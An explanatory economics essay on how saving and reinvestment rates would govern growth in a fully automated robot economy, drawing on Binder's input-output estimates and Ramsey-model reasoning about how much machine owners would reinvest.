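# Saving, investment and demand in an economy where robots build robots

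## What is a self-expanding robot economy, and why does reinvestment matter?

In a self-expanding robot economy, machines do every task needed to produce goods and to build more machines, a condition known as full automation. Machines run the mines, smelters, chip plants, power stations and assembly lines that supply one another, so the whole system can grow without more human workers, even if no single robot can copy itself.

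The output of such an economy has two uses, consumption and investment. Consumption is output that satisfies wants, such as meals, heated homes and medical care. Investment is output that replaces or adds to capital, which means produced things that help to make other things, such as factories, power plants, robots and computers. Buying shares from another investor does not count as investment here, since it only changes who owns a factory. A tonne of steel can go into a family car or into a press that stamps car doors, but not both. The share of output that people invest each year largely determines how fast the economy grows.

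### One small economy

Suppose an island has robots and factories worth $1,000. In a year they produce goods worth $700, after subtracting the cost of materials, and $100 worth of machinery wears out, which economists call depreciation. That leaves an income of $600, so the return on capital is $600 divided by $1,000, or 60% a year.

The islanders consume $300 of their output. The other $400 is their gross saving, which takes the form of new machines and is therefore also the island's gross investment. Of those machines, $100 worth replace ones that wore out, so net saving and net investment are $300. The gross saving rate is 400/700, or 57%, and the net saving rate is 300/600, or 50%. The island starts the next year with $1,300 of capital, 30% more than before.

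The 30% comes from a relation that holds generally:

growth rate = net saving rate × return on capital

Here the growth rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The capital stock must grow at this rate, because net investment per unit of capital equals the share of income invested times income per unit of capital. Output grows at the same rate only if a new machine earns as much as the old ones did.

Here are the island's options with the return held at 60%. The doubling times assume continuous growth, so they equal 0.69 divided by the growth rate.

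| Net saving rate | Consumption in the first year | Gross investment | Gross saving rate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $540 | $160 | 23% | 6% | 11.5 years |
| 50% | $300 | $400 | 57% | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 90% | $60 | $640 | 91% | 54% | 1.3 years |

The machines and the technology are the same in every row. The islanders who save half initially consume $240 less than those who save a tenth, but they consume more after about two and a half years.

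The difference between gross and net saving also matters. If the islanders consumed all $600 of their income, their gross saving rate would still be 14%, but the island would not grow.

The United States is close to that position. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), output in 2025 was $30.8 trillion. Households consumed $21.0 trillion and government another $4.2 trillion in services such as schooling and defence, together about 82% of output. Gross investment was $6.6 trillion, but $5.1 trillion of capital wore out or lost its value, so net investment was only about 5% of output.

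Americans themselves saved even less. Their gross saving was 17.1% of gross national income (Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), *Gross saving as a percentage of gross national income*), and their net saving was just $139 billion in 2025, under half a percent of output (BEA, *Net saving*). Money from abroad covered most of the gap between net saving and net investment. Gross saving has since risen to a yearly rate of $6.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026 (BEA, *Gross Saving*), which is still less than a fifth of output.

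### Why extra factories earn less while workers are scarce

Americans do not invest far more partly because it would not pay. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of hammers, where a third is less useful than the first two as long as people have only two hands. Each addition of capital per worker raises output, but by less than the one before. Wages rise because each hour of work has more equipment behind it, and the income from each unit of capital falls.

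The return on machines can fall steeply as their number grows. Suppose a machine costs $100, brings in $18 a year and loses $8 a year to wear, for a return of 10%. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, a standard textbook formula (the Cobb–Douglas production function, with a third of income going to capital) implies that each machine brings in about $11, and the return drops to a little over 3%. If the number doubles again, each machine brings in about $7, which does not cover its wear, so nobody would knowingly pay for the second doubling.

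Not all economists accept that returns fall this fast. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that capital has long been a good substitute for labour, in which case owners could keep accumulating it with little loss of return. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past, and cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies which found, robustly for the US, that capital does not substitute easily for labour. The fairly steady growth of the leading economies over centuries also supports Trammell's view. If capital could already have expanded without more workers, each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate.

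In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that building many more factories today would be pointless because there would be no workers to staff them, so most reinvestment merely replaces worn-out capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) Binder probably attributes too much to this single cause, since people also consume because they would rather have things now. But scarce labour does explain why even very patient savers cannot bring about rapid growth today.

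Full automation changes this because factories can build robots to do the work of people. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It replaces about $260,000 of labour a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Only early robots would pay for themselves this quickly, because the price of the work they do would fall as robots became common. The lasting change is that returns no longer have to fall as capital accumulates. If the island doubles both its factories and the robots that staff them, output doubles, and the second $1,000 of capital earns the same 60% as the first.

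Growth would still face other limits. Ore deposits and oil fields do not double when the number of robots does. Some tasks might also be hard to automate for a time, though Binder argues that this would slow growth less than one might expect: if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

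### How fast could the machines multiply?

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses government statistics to estimate how high the return on capital could go, which is partly an engineering question. It combines two older pieces of work. In the 1930s, Wassily Leontief began compiling input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. In 1945, John von Neumann published a way to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all of its output in production.

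1. Binder starts with recipes. US tables for 2017 record what each of 398 industries bought from the others, and dividing each purchase by the buyer's output gives, for example, the cents' worth of steel in a dollar's worth of cars.
2. To these Binder adds the buildings and equipment that each industry needs for every dollar of yearly output, including a share of the roads, water systems and public power plants that private firms rely on.
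3. Then comes wear. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures 2–4%, and the economy has to make good that loss before it can grow.
4. Next Binder replaces the workers. Every job requires computing, and physical jobs require a robot body as well. In the central case a $30,000 body does the work of about four full-time employees, while $425,000 of data-centre equipment replaces about 130.
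5. Finally Binder sets consumption and foreign trade to zero and looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at one common rate without any of them running short of supplies.

The last step is to solve x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. Only one value of g allows a positive output in every industry, and that value is the maximum growth rate. With a single industry, it is output minus materials minus wear, divided by capital. On the island that is $600 over $1,000, or 60%, which equals the return on capital, and the island grows that fast only if it saves everything.

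The answer depends on how many hours a week the plants run, because a mill that works two shifts needs half as much capital per tonne as a mill that works one. Binder therefore repeats the calculation for plants as their owners use them now, for emergency use (all-hours operation as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance), and for a theoretical limit of 168 hours a week with no stops. The maximum growth rates per year are these:

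| Costs included | Current use | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

At a rate of 0.56, output doubles in about 1.2 years, and at 0.79 it doubles in under eleven months. After the allowances for depletion and delay, the rate is 0.59 under emergency use, which doubles output every 1.2 years, and 0.95 under round-the-clock running, which doubles it every nine months. Binder expects a real robot economy to fall between the last two rates.

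Delays matter so much because the economy can grow so quickly. When output can double in ten months, leaving materials in a half-built factory for two years means missing more than a doubling. The bottom row assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Since builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to roughly a year of construction, which is ordinary for a factory today and longer than the 168 days Tesla took in Shanghai.

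The allowance for energy looks more generous. The third row doubles the capital needed for mining and for oil and gas, partly to stand in for a switch away from fossil fuels. But when Binder models that switch directly, with 2030 costs and plants at emergency use, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of batteries, before any delays. The switch may soon be necessary, since building enough capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder also writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the result significantly, yet the earlier tables show a substantial drop in that case, from 0.79 to 0.46 at emergency use. The economy would still double in a year and a half, which is extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

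The United States does not appear to be a special case. Using coarser data and treating labour as free, Binder finds an average of 0.54 for a group of rich countries, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of faulty data. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, reaches a similar figure with a much simpler method. It divides the yearly value added by US manufacturing by the value of its physical capital. The ratio is about one half, which suggests a doubling in two years. Forethought shortens this to about a year on the grounds that automated factories would run day and night under better management. The two results are not fully independent, as Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

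These calculations estimate what would be possible under full automation; they are not forecasts. They take the robots' abilities as given and hold all other technology at 2017 methods, which Binder considers conservative. At the maximum growth rate, machinery makes up 17% of output, against 1% today, and construction 20%, against 5%. Binder models the transition between the two economies separately. Leontief's tables have a good record. In 1945 they gave US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but that projection covered only five years and did not involve a sixteenfold rise in machinery's share of output. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

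Step five's assumption of zero consumption is the least realistic entry, because people will consume something. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. Given the relation between saving and growth, this implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, which puts the estimate among the more favourable cases. With a maximum rate of 0.59, reinvesting half of output would double the economy every 28 months. In either case, consumption would double as often as the stock of machines, because people would still consume half of a growing total.

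## How much does the saving rate change the speed of expansion?

Those doubling times describe an economy that already consists mostly of automated mines, mills, power stations and machine shops. No such economy exists yet, so people would first have to build its core from what present-day industry can supply. Only then could the automated factories grow mainly by supplying one another. The saving rate matters in both phases, but in different ways.

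### Building the first automated factories

Binder separates the two phases with a simple model. Suppose investors divert a constant share i of today's yearly output, Y, into a new sector in which machines do all the work, and suppose this sector reinvests everything it earns. Its capital, K, then grows through its own reinvestment, at the maximum growth rate g, and through the yearly contribution from outside:

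dK/dt = gK + iY

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the whole economy does today. If a dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, this happens when K = κY. The time it takes is therefore

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/i)

Binder puts the ceiling on i at about 13%. Private investment in the United States is about 18% of output, but only about 13% takes the form of structures, equipment and housing, and an automated steelworks has little use for most of what the rest of the economy makes. At 13% the first doubling takes about five years. At 0.1% it takes about twelve. (With g at 0.6 and κ at 3, roughly the US ratio of capital to output, I get T = 4.5 and 12.5 years.)

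A contribution 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only seven or eight years. A sector that starts 130 times smaller needs about seven more doublings to reach the same size, since 2 to the seventh power is 128, and each doubling takes 14 months at a growth rate of 0.6 per year.

Saving still matters. In the 0.1% case, outsiders contribute just over 1% of one year's output in total, which is less than half a percent of the capital the sector ends up with. The sector's owners supply the rest by consuming nothing. By the time output has doubled, half of it is going into investment, even though i is still 0.1%.

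To see how much depends on this, let the owners reinvest only a share s of what the sector earns. The growth rate g then becomes sg throughout, and T = ln(1 + sgκ/i)/(sg). With the same g and κ as before, the first doubling takes this many years:

| Share of earnings reinvested | i = 13% | i = 1% | i = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5 | 8.7 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 15 | 23 |
| 25% | 10 | 26 | 41 |
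| 10% | 14 | 49 | 87 |

If the owners consumed three-quarters of their earnings, the same cut in outside investment would delay the doubling by about 30 years instead of eight. A small initial contribution is enough only if the owners of the first robot factories keep reinvesting the proceeds.

The model's inputs are not quite consistent. A sector whose capital is worth three years of its output cannot grow by 60% a year, because reinvesting all its output would add only a third to its capital each year. The ratio of three describes today's economy, including its houses and offices, while the growth rate describes an economy of machinery and construction. If wear takes 10% of capital a year, a growth rate of 0.6 requires a ratio of about 1.4 or less. With that ratio and full reinvestment, the doubling times fall to 3.4 and 11.3 years, so Binder's doubling times are slightly too long, but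 the gap between them is almost unchanged.

Outside investors might also supply more than the initial capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that returns this high would draw in money from elsewhere until the market was saturated, so at first the stock of robots could grow faster than its own earnings would allow. In Binder's model this corresponds to a high i, and growth is then limited by how fast robots can be built.

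*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving out of income from capital and from artificial labour (AI and robots that do work-like tasks) covers the cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks. Before that point, automation still depends partly on the savings of workers whose wages it may be reducing.

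Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which $33 goes to the owners of ordinary capital, $20 to the owners of artificial labour and $47 to workers. If both groups of owners save 40% of their income, they provide about $21. If continued automation costs $25 a year, workers have to supply the remaining $4. Once the income from artificial labour has risen to $35, the owners save about $27 and no longer need the workers' money. Edhan and Hellman point out that this can happen well before machines do all the work, and that an economy can also automate most of its work without reaching that point. Binder's automated sector doesn't need workers' savings, because its owners save 100% of their income from the start.

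### Why money cannot buy machine tools that nobody has made

The simple model treats output as one substance that people can turn into anything. To do without that assumption, Binder also models the transition industry by industry, using a version of the 2017 US tables with 71 sectors. Each industry has an installed capacity k and produces an output x, and the plan has to satisfy

x − Ax − c ≥ Dk + B(dk/dt), with 0 ≤ x ≤ k

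The left side is what remains of each product after industry has used some as materials and people have consumed c. The right side is the replacements for worn-out capital plus the goods that go into new capacity. As before, A, D and B stand for materials, replacements and capital requirements. When c is zero and every plant runs at capacity and grows at the rate g, the condition reduces to the equation for the maximum growth rate.

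Imaginary planners can take the fastest feasible path to almost any final product in much the same way. According to the turnpike theorem, if the period is long enough, they do best to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the product they want near the end, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach the motorway.

Binder first holds consumption at today's level and puts all other output into growth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. Among the most important industries, energy grows most slowly, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses utility output as a rough measure of the size of the economy. Utility output doubles in 4.3 years if plants keep their present hours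 and in 2.4 years if they run around the clock except for maintenance.

The next step is to cap the share of output that goes into gross investment. The economy invests less than the cap allows if that is necessary to keep consumption at today's level. The table gives the years until energy output has doubled and then quadrupled, assuming plants run around the clock. "Delay" means the average time between using materials and having a working plant.

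| Cap on gross saving | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4, then 3.9 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.7, then 7.9 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

At a saving rate of 20%, without delays, the first doubling takes just under six years. This is the case to compare with today's behaviour, because gross investment in the United States is only about 21% of output, although Binder describes 30% as roughly the present gross saving rate.

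Raising saving from 20% to 50% therefore more than halves the first doubling time, while going from 50% to 70% shortens it by only about two months and going beyond 70% makes almost no difference. The obstacle is the small size of the industries that make capital goods. Spending less on restaurant meals frees money, but a restaurant's chefs and ovens can't make lathes. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals account for 0.6% of output today and 6.7% at the maximum growth rate, and machinery's share has to rise sixteenfold. Those shares are in today's prices, so the multiples are rough, but they show why the change takes time. Even if machine builders doubled their output every six months, a sixteenfold increase would take two years.

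Making better use of existing buildings and equipment would not help much either. The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, many of them in housing, shops and hospitals. Binder lets the planner demolish these and recover some of their components, and finds that doing so saves a few months at most. The gain is small because people are using most of the buildings, and houses contain little that is useful for building factories.

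The floor under consumption is also part of the explanation. When Binder holds consumption flat, the saving rate passes 60% only around the second year and approaches 90% around the fourth. A 70% cap therefore has little effect before energy output has doubled. A government willing to cut consumption below today's level, perhaps for military reasons, might expand slightly faster than these runs suggest, but the shortage of machine tools would still limit it.

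Neither limit lasts. Without delays, the second doubling takes 1.5 years at a saving rate of 70%, 1.9 years at 50% and 2.8 years at 30%. By then the economy has many more machine builders, and the pace depends increasingly on how much people save. At 50%, the doubling time is already close to the prediction from the relation between saving and growth. That relation gives a growth rate of half the 71-sector version's maximum of 0.71, or a doubling about every two years.

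In the early years, delays matter at least as much as saving. At a saving rate of 50%, a half-year delay adds about 1.7 years to the first doubling, whereas cutting the saving rate from 50% to 30% adds 1.2 years. With a 50% saving rate and a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3. Running plants longer hours also has a large effect, without requiring anyone to consume less.

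### What higher saving does to consumption

People who save more have less to consume at first and more later, because a smaller share of a fast-growing output eventually exceeds a larger share of a slow-growing one. The following table shows yearly consumption at three net saving rates in an economy that is already automated, with an initial income of $100 and a maximum growth rate of 0.6.

| Net saving rate | At the start | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
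|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80 | $102 | $129 | $209 |
| 50% | $50 | $91 | $166 | $551 |
| 80% | $20 | $52 | $136 | $931 |

Those who save 50% catch up with those who save 20% after a little over two and a half years. Those who save 80% take another two and a half years to overtake those who save 50%.

Which row is best depends on the date at which consumption is measured. Consumption after t years is (1 − s)e^(sgt) for each dollar of initial income, which is largest when the saving rate s is 1 − 1/(gt). Someone who cared only about consumption eight years from now would save 79% of income. The best rate is 58% for a date four years away and zero for any date within the first 20 months.

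Binder's transition runs follow a similar pattern, except that the floor on consumption prevents an initial drop, so people forgo only increases. Saving rates of 60–80% lead to higher consumption than low rates within a few years, and far higher by the eighth year. Consumption could not rise immediately in any case, because several industries already devote their entire surplus to it and have to build capacity before they can deliver more. When Binder makes consumption grow at a steady rate, the model needs a year before the increases begin.

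### A perfect planner, old techniques and ready-made robots

In a market economy, the build-out would depend on investors noticing the opportunity, and without a planner to coordinate them, they might order robot factories before anyone had ordered the power stations to run them. Binder expects them to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so that the prices of physical goods rise at first. Some of the extra saving would then go into paying more for the same machines. High prices would also give machine builders a strong reason to expand and reopen idle plants, so investment might end up roughly where a planner would have directed it. I expect that would happen late, so I would treat the doubling times above as near the fast end for these techniques.

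Techniques would probably improve. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers what would happen if producers chose their methods for a world of cheap robot labour. They could do without offices and driver's cabs, bring every plant closer to the standard of the best, and build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which used more workers but less machinery per tonne. Binder's central estimate is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The most secure gain comes from dropping what exists only for human workers, which raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88, with delays included. The larger figures depend on rougher guesses, such as how lightly a machine can be built and still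 be useful.

Better techniques would not remove the delays, and delays would in turn weaken the effect of saving. Suppose capital would grow at a rate a without delays, but new machines start work only after τ years. Growth at a steady rate g then has to satisfy

g = a e^(−gτ)

A delay of half a year lowers a growth rate of 0.79 to 0.59, and a growth rate of 2 to 1.13. If people in the faster economy save half their income instead of all of it, growth without the delay falls from 2 to 1, a loss of 50%. With the delay, growth falls from 1.13 to 0.70, a loss of 38%.

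A more radical possibility is that production itself generates improvements. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), economic activity produces data, and data allow further automation. The growth rate rises as the economy expands, and in the model's equations output becomes infinite at a finite date as long as the saving rate stays above some fixed positive level. Real output cannot become infinite, so some limit left out of the model would have to prevent this. But if production methods improve in this way, growth could keep accelerating even at a modest saving rate. In Binder's transition model, by contrast, the growth rate at a constant saving rate rises only until the mix of industries has adjusted, and then levels off.

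Binder also assumes that automation is complete on the first day, whereas real robot makers would start with human staff and a small industry. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They think production could plausibly reach 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. One bottleneck is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. The world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. Such bottlenecks can take years to clear, even with urgency and money. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

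A model with 71 sectors cannot reveal a bottleneck of this kind, because it averages reducers together with much simpler machinery. The same goes for advanced chips. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that chip plants are so complex and have such long lead times that they could hold everything else back, however much people spent on them. Binder doubted it, since chips make up a small part of the capital required, but conceded that the problem might be hidden in a larger sector. This seems to me the more serious objection, because a component can be cheap and still stop production if no one can make enough of it.

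The starting point could also be better than Binder assumes. By the time machines can do everything, companies may already have spent years expanding robot and machinery production, which would shorten the transition.

The speed of expansion would also depend on where the factories are built. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an old car plant can take as little as six months. A two-year project means an average wait of about a year. With that wait, Binder's table shows energy output first doubling in 5.8 years at a saving rate of 50% and in 6.7 years at 30%. The second doubling takes another 2.6 years at 50% and more than 3.3 years at 30%.

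## How much of their income would owners choose to reinvest?

After the first few years, how fast an automated economy grows depends heavily on whether its owners invest a third of their income, half of it or nearly all. Economists usually study such choices with a model that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928. In the model, a single decision-maker divides income between consumption and investment to maximize total wellbeing over all future years. In an automated economy, this person can stand for the owners of the machines, who receive nearly all the income.

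Two numbers describe the decision-maker's preferences. One is the discount rate, ρ. If ρ is 2%, wellbeing a year from now counts for about 2% less than wellbeing today. The other is the elasticity of marginal utility, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the usual version of the model, an extra unit of consumption is worth c^(−θ) to someone who already consumes c. When consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much as before if θ is 1, 35% as much if it is 1.5, and a quarter as much if it is 2.

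### One unit now or 1 + r units later

Suppose an owner gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return r. The sacrifice costs c₀^(−θ), where c₀ is this year's consumption. Next year the owner has 1 + r units to consume, each worth c₁^(−θ), and discounting divides their value by 1 + ρ. If the gain were larger than the cost, the owner should invest more, and if it were smaller, less. Under the best plan the two are therefore equal:

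c₀^(−θ) = (1 + r) c₁^(−θ) / (1 + ρ)

Rearranging gives

(c₁/c₀)^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ)

The last step is to take logarithms and shrink the year to a very short period, over which ln(1 + r) is almost the same as r. The growth rate of consumption is then

g = (r − ρ)/θ

Consumption grows whenever the return exceeds the discount rate. It grows faster if θ is low, because the owner then minds less about having little now and a great deal later. (Economists also run this rule backwards, to work out from bond prices how much growth investors expect.)

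If the return stays the same however much capital there is, capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If it grew more slowly, the owner would eventually run out of it, and if it grew faster, the owner would pile up machines whose output nobody ever consumed. Growth also equals the net saving rate times the return, as on the island, so the saving rate is

s = g/r = (1 − ρ/r)/θ

With the island's return of 60%, the formula gives these net saving rates, with the doubling time of output in brackets:

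| Discount rate | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% (1.2 years) | 64% (1.8 years) | 48% (2.4 years) |
| 10% | 83% (1.4 years) | 56% (2.1 years) | 42% (2.8 years) |
| 30% | 50% (2.3 years) | 33% (3.5 years) | 25% (4.6 years) |

In the middle cell, the islanders invest $333 of their $600 income on top of replacing worn-out machines. Their gross saving rate, which counts the replacements, is 62%. Even the lowest entry, 25%, corresponds to 36% gross, well above today's American rate of about 21%. All these rates assume the economy already has the right mix of industries.

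### Why a very high return does not make everyone save everything

A higher return affects saving in two opposite ways. It encourages owners to save because each unit saved buys more later. But it also makes them richer later even if they don't save more, so an extra unit will be less useful to them then, which encourages them to spend now.

The balance between them depends on θ. Rearranging the saving formula shows how much an owner consumes each year per unit of capital:

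consumption/capital = [ρ + (θ − 1)r]/θ

If θ is 1, the owner consumes a fraction of the capital equal to the discount rate, ρ, every year, regardless of the return. With $1,000 of capital and a discount rate of 10%, that is $100 a year. If the return rises from 20% to 60%, income rises from $200 to $600, the owner invests all of the extra $400, and the saving rate rises from 50% to 83%.

When the return rises from 20% to 60%, an owner with a θ of 2 instead consumes half of the extra income. Income rises from $200 to $600, and consumption from $150 to $350. The saving rate still increases, from 25% to 42%, but it can never exceed 50%, because the formula caps it at 1/θ. Very high returns lead people to save nearly everything only if θ is close to 1.

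High returns also make ordinary impatience much less important. At a return of 5% and a θ of 1.5, someone with a discount rate of 5% would save nothing, while someone with a discount rate of 1% would save 53%. At a return of 60%, the same two people would save 61% and 66%.

The same preferences that lead Americans to save very little today could lead them to invest most of their income if the return on capital were much higher. In a rich country, the return on capital is roughly 5% and consumption grows by roughly 2% a year. A discount rate of 2% and a θ of 1.5 fit these numbers, since (5% − 2%)/1.5 is 2%. Capital in the United States is worth three years of output, so for capital to keep up with output growth of 2% a year, net investment has to be 6% of output. The actual figure is about 5%. If people with these preferences earned a constant return of 60%, then by the formula they would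 save 64% of their income.

Other preferences fit today's numbers equally well. A θ of 1 with a discount rate of 3% also gives growth of 2%, and so does a θ of 2 with a discount rate of 1%. At a return of 60%, the first pair implies a saving rate of 95% and the second 49%. So we can't infer how much people would save at a 60% return from how they respond to a 5% return without separate evidence on θ.

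### What economists know about θ

A fair amount of such evidence suggests that θ is somewhat above 1. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the range of estimates at about 1 to 2. One approach estimates θ from people's working hours. If extra consumption lost its value very quickly, people would cut their hours sharply after a pay rise, because they would have little use for the extra money. Binder cites the economist Raj Chetty, who argues on these grounds that high values of θ are hard to justify.

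Another approach is to measure how much consumption people postpone when interest rates rise. This gives an estimate of 1/θ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. *GATE* (2025), a model of automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, relies on a review of 2,735 such estimates. The average for the United States is 0.594, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.7.

Binder also cites a survey of economists in which the most common answer for θ was 1 and the mean was 1.35. The survey, reported in *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), asked over 200 experts how to weigh future costs and benefits. Their most common answer for the rate of pure impatience was zero, with a median of 0.5% and a mean of 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018).

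The survey is weaker evidence about owners than the other two approaches. The experts were advising on how society should evaluate long-term projects, and they gave more weight to ethics than to observed behaviour. Someone who thinks a government should never give future people less weight than people alive today can still prefer to spend their own money sooner rather than later. Similarly, an economist might choose a high value of θ out of concern for the poor, but that value would be of little use in predicting how the owner of a robot factory would spend the profits.

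If θ is between 1.35 and 1.7 and the discount rate is between 2% and 10%, owners earning a 60% return would save between 49% and 72% of their income. That range seems reasonable for people who expect to keep what they own. It suggests that Binder's frequent example, in which owners reinvest half, is slightly cautious.

Binder's illustration falls within this range. Allowing for consumption on Ramsey's principles lowers the growth rate from a maximum of 0.59 to 0.32 for plants at emergency use, and from 0.95 to 0.57 for round-the-clock running. A θ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% give (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.33 and (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 = 0.57, which match both results to within rounding. Owners would save about 55% of their income in the first case and 60% in the second, and output would double every 2.2 and 1.2 years respectively.

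On these numbers, running plants around the clock would raise growth about as much as giving up consumption altogether. An economy that saves 60% of its income and never stops its plants grows at 0.57, while one that saves everything but runs its plants at emergency hours grows at 0.59.

### Fear of catastrophe or confiscation

A discount rate ρ of 10% is much higher than the experts' answers, but ρ includes more than impatience. People also discount the future because they might not live to enjoy it. Suppose there is a constant yearly risk h of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The chance of being alive after t years is then e^(−ht), and the weight on wellbeing at that date, already reduced for impatience, is multiplied by this chance. The two rates therefore add up. If impatience is 2% and the yearly risk is 8%, ρ is 10%.

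At a risk of 8% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 55%. To reach the table's bottom row, where ρ is 30%, owners would have to expect a 50% chance of dying within two and a half years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that ρ would be small in a stable world, but that rapid growth driven by autonomous AI may not produce a stable world, because of existential risk and political instability.

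Owners would still have to be extremely afraid of catastrophe to stop expanding altogether. At a return of 60%, owners who discount the future at 2% a year would keep adding to their capital until they thought there was a 44% chance of catastrophe within the next year. At a return of 5%, a yearly risk of 3% would be enough to stop them. So a risk that would end net saving today would only reduce it slightly in an automated economy.

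Confiscation works the same way if the owner would still have something else to live on, such as a public income. The state takes everything the owner has saved, so each unit invested pays off for the owner only if the seizure has not yet happened, and the yearly risk of seizure again adds to ρ. Unlike a catastrophe, a seizure leaves the factories standing, and their new owner might reinvest more than the old one did.

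The fear of losing only part of one's capital can have the opposite effect. Imagine a yearly risk h of a war or a levy that would destroy or remove a fraction d of what an owner has. The owner would survive, poorer, and would then value each remaining machine more. In the model, this is equivalent to changing the discount rate from ρ to

ρ + h[1 − (1 − d)^(1 − θ)]

If θ is 1, the term in brackets is zero, and the risk makes no difference to saving. If θ is above 1, the term is negative, and owners save more. For example, with a θ of 2 and a discount rate of 10%, a 5% yearly risk of losing half their capital has the same effect as lowering the discount rate to 5%, which raises the saving rate from 42% to 46%. Owners may therefore have reason to save more if they fear a war that most factories would survive, even though fear of an asteroid that would destroy everything gives them reason to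 spend more.

People may also misjudge these risks or disagree widely about them. Reinvestment depends on the owners' beliefs, so owners who think the danger is small would keep investing even if most of the public expected disaster.

### When the model has no answer

The formula gives nonsense for some values. If θ is 0.5, the discount rate is 10% and the return is 60%, it gives a saving rate of 167%.

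The reason is that waiting always pays. Imagine an owner who wants to use some capital for one great feast. After t years, the capital has grown by a factor of e^(rt). The pleasure from the feast increases only as the size of the feast to the power 1 − θ, and discounting shrinks it by e^(−ρt). Its value today is therefore proportional to

e^([(1 − θ)r − ρ]t)

With these numbers, the exponent is 0.2t, so a feast in 10 years is worth 7.4 times as much as one today, and a feast in 20 years 55 times as much. A later date is always better, but an owner who always waits never eats, so no plan is best and the model has no solution.

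This happens whenever θ is below 1 and the return exceeds ρ/(1 − θ). The problem is easy to overlook at familiar returns. With a θ of 0.8 and a discount rate of 2%, it arises only when the return passes 10%, but the return in an automated economy could be far higher. If θ is above 1, the problem does not arise, because extra consumption loses value so quickly that any amount of future consumption, however large, is worth only a limited amount.

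Most estimates of θ are above 1, but the review of estimates behind GATE also found that people in richer countries are more willing to postpone consumption. The value of 1/θ is about 0.13 higher for each doubling of income per person. Starting from the American average of 0.594, four doublings would raise 1/θ to 1.11 and lower θ to 0.9. With a 60% return, there would then be no best plan unless the discount rate was above 6%. This extrapolates a pattern across present-day countries to an economy 16 times richer, so it deserves little weight, but it shows that θ could fall into the range where the model fails.

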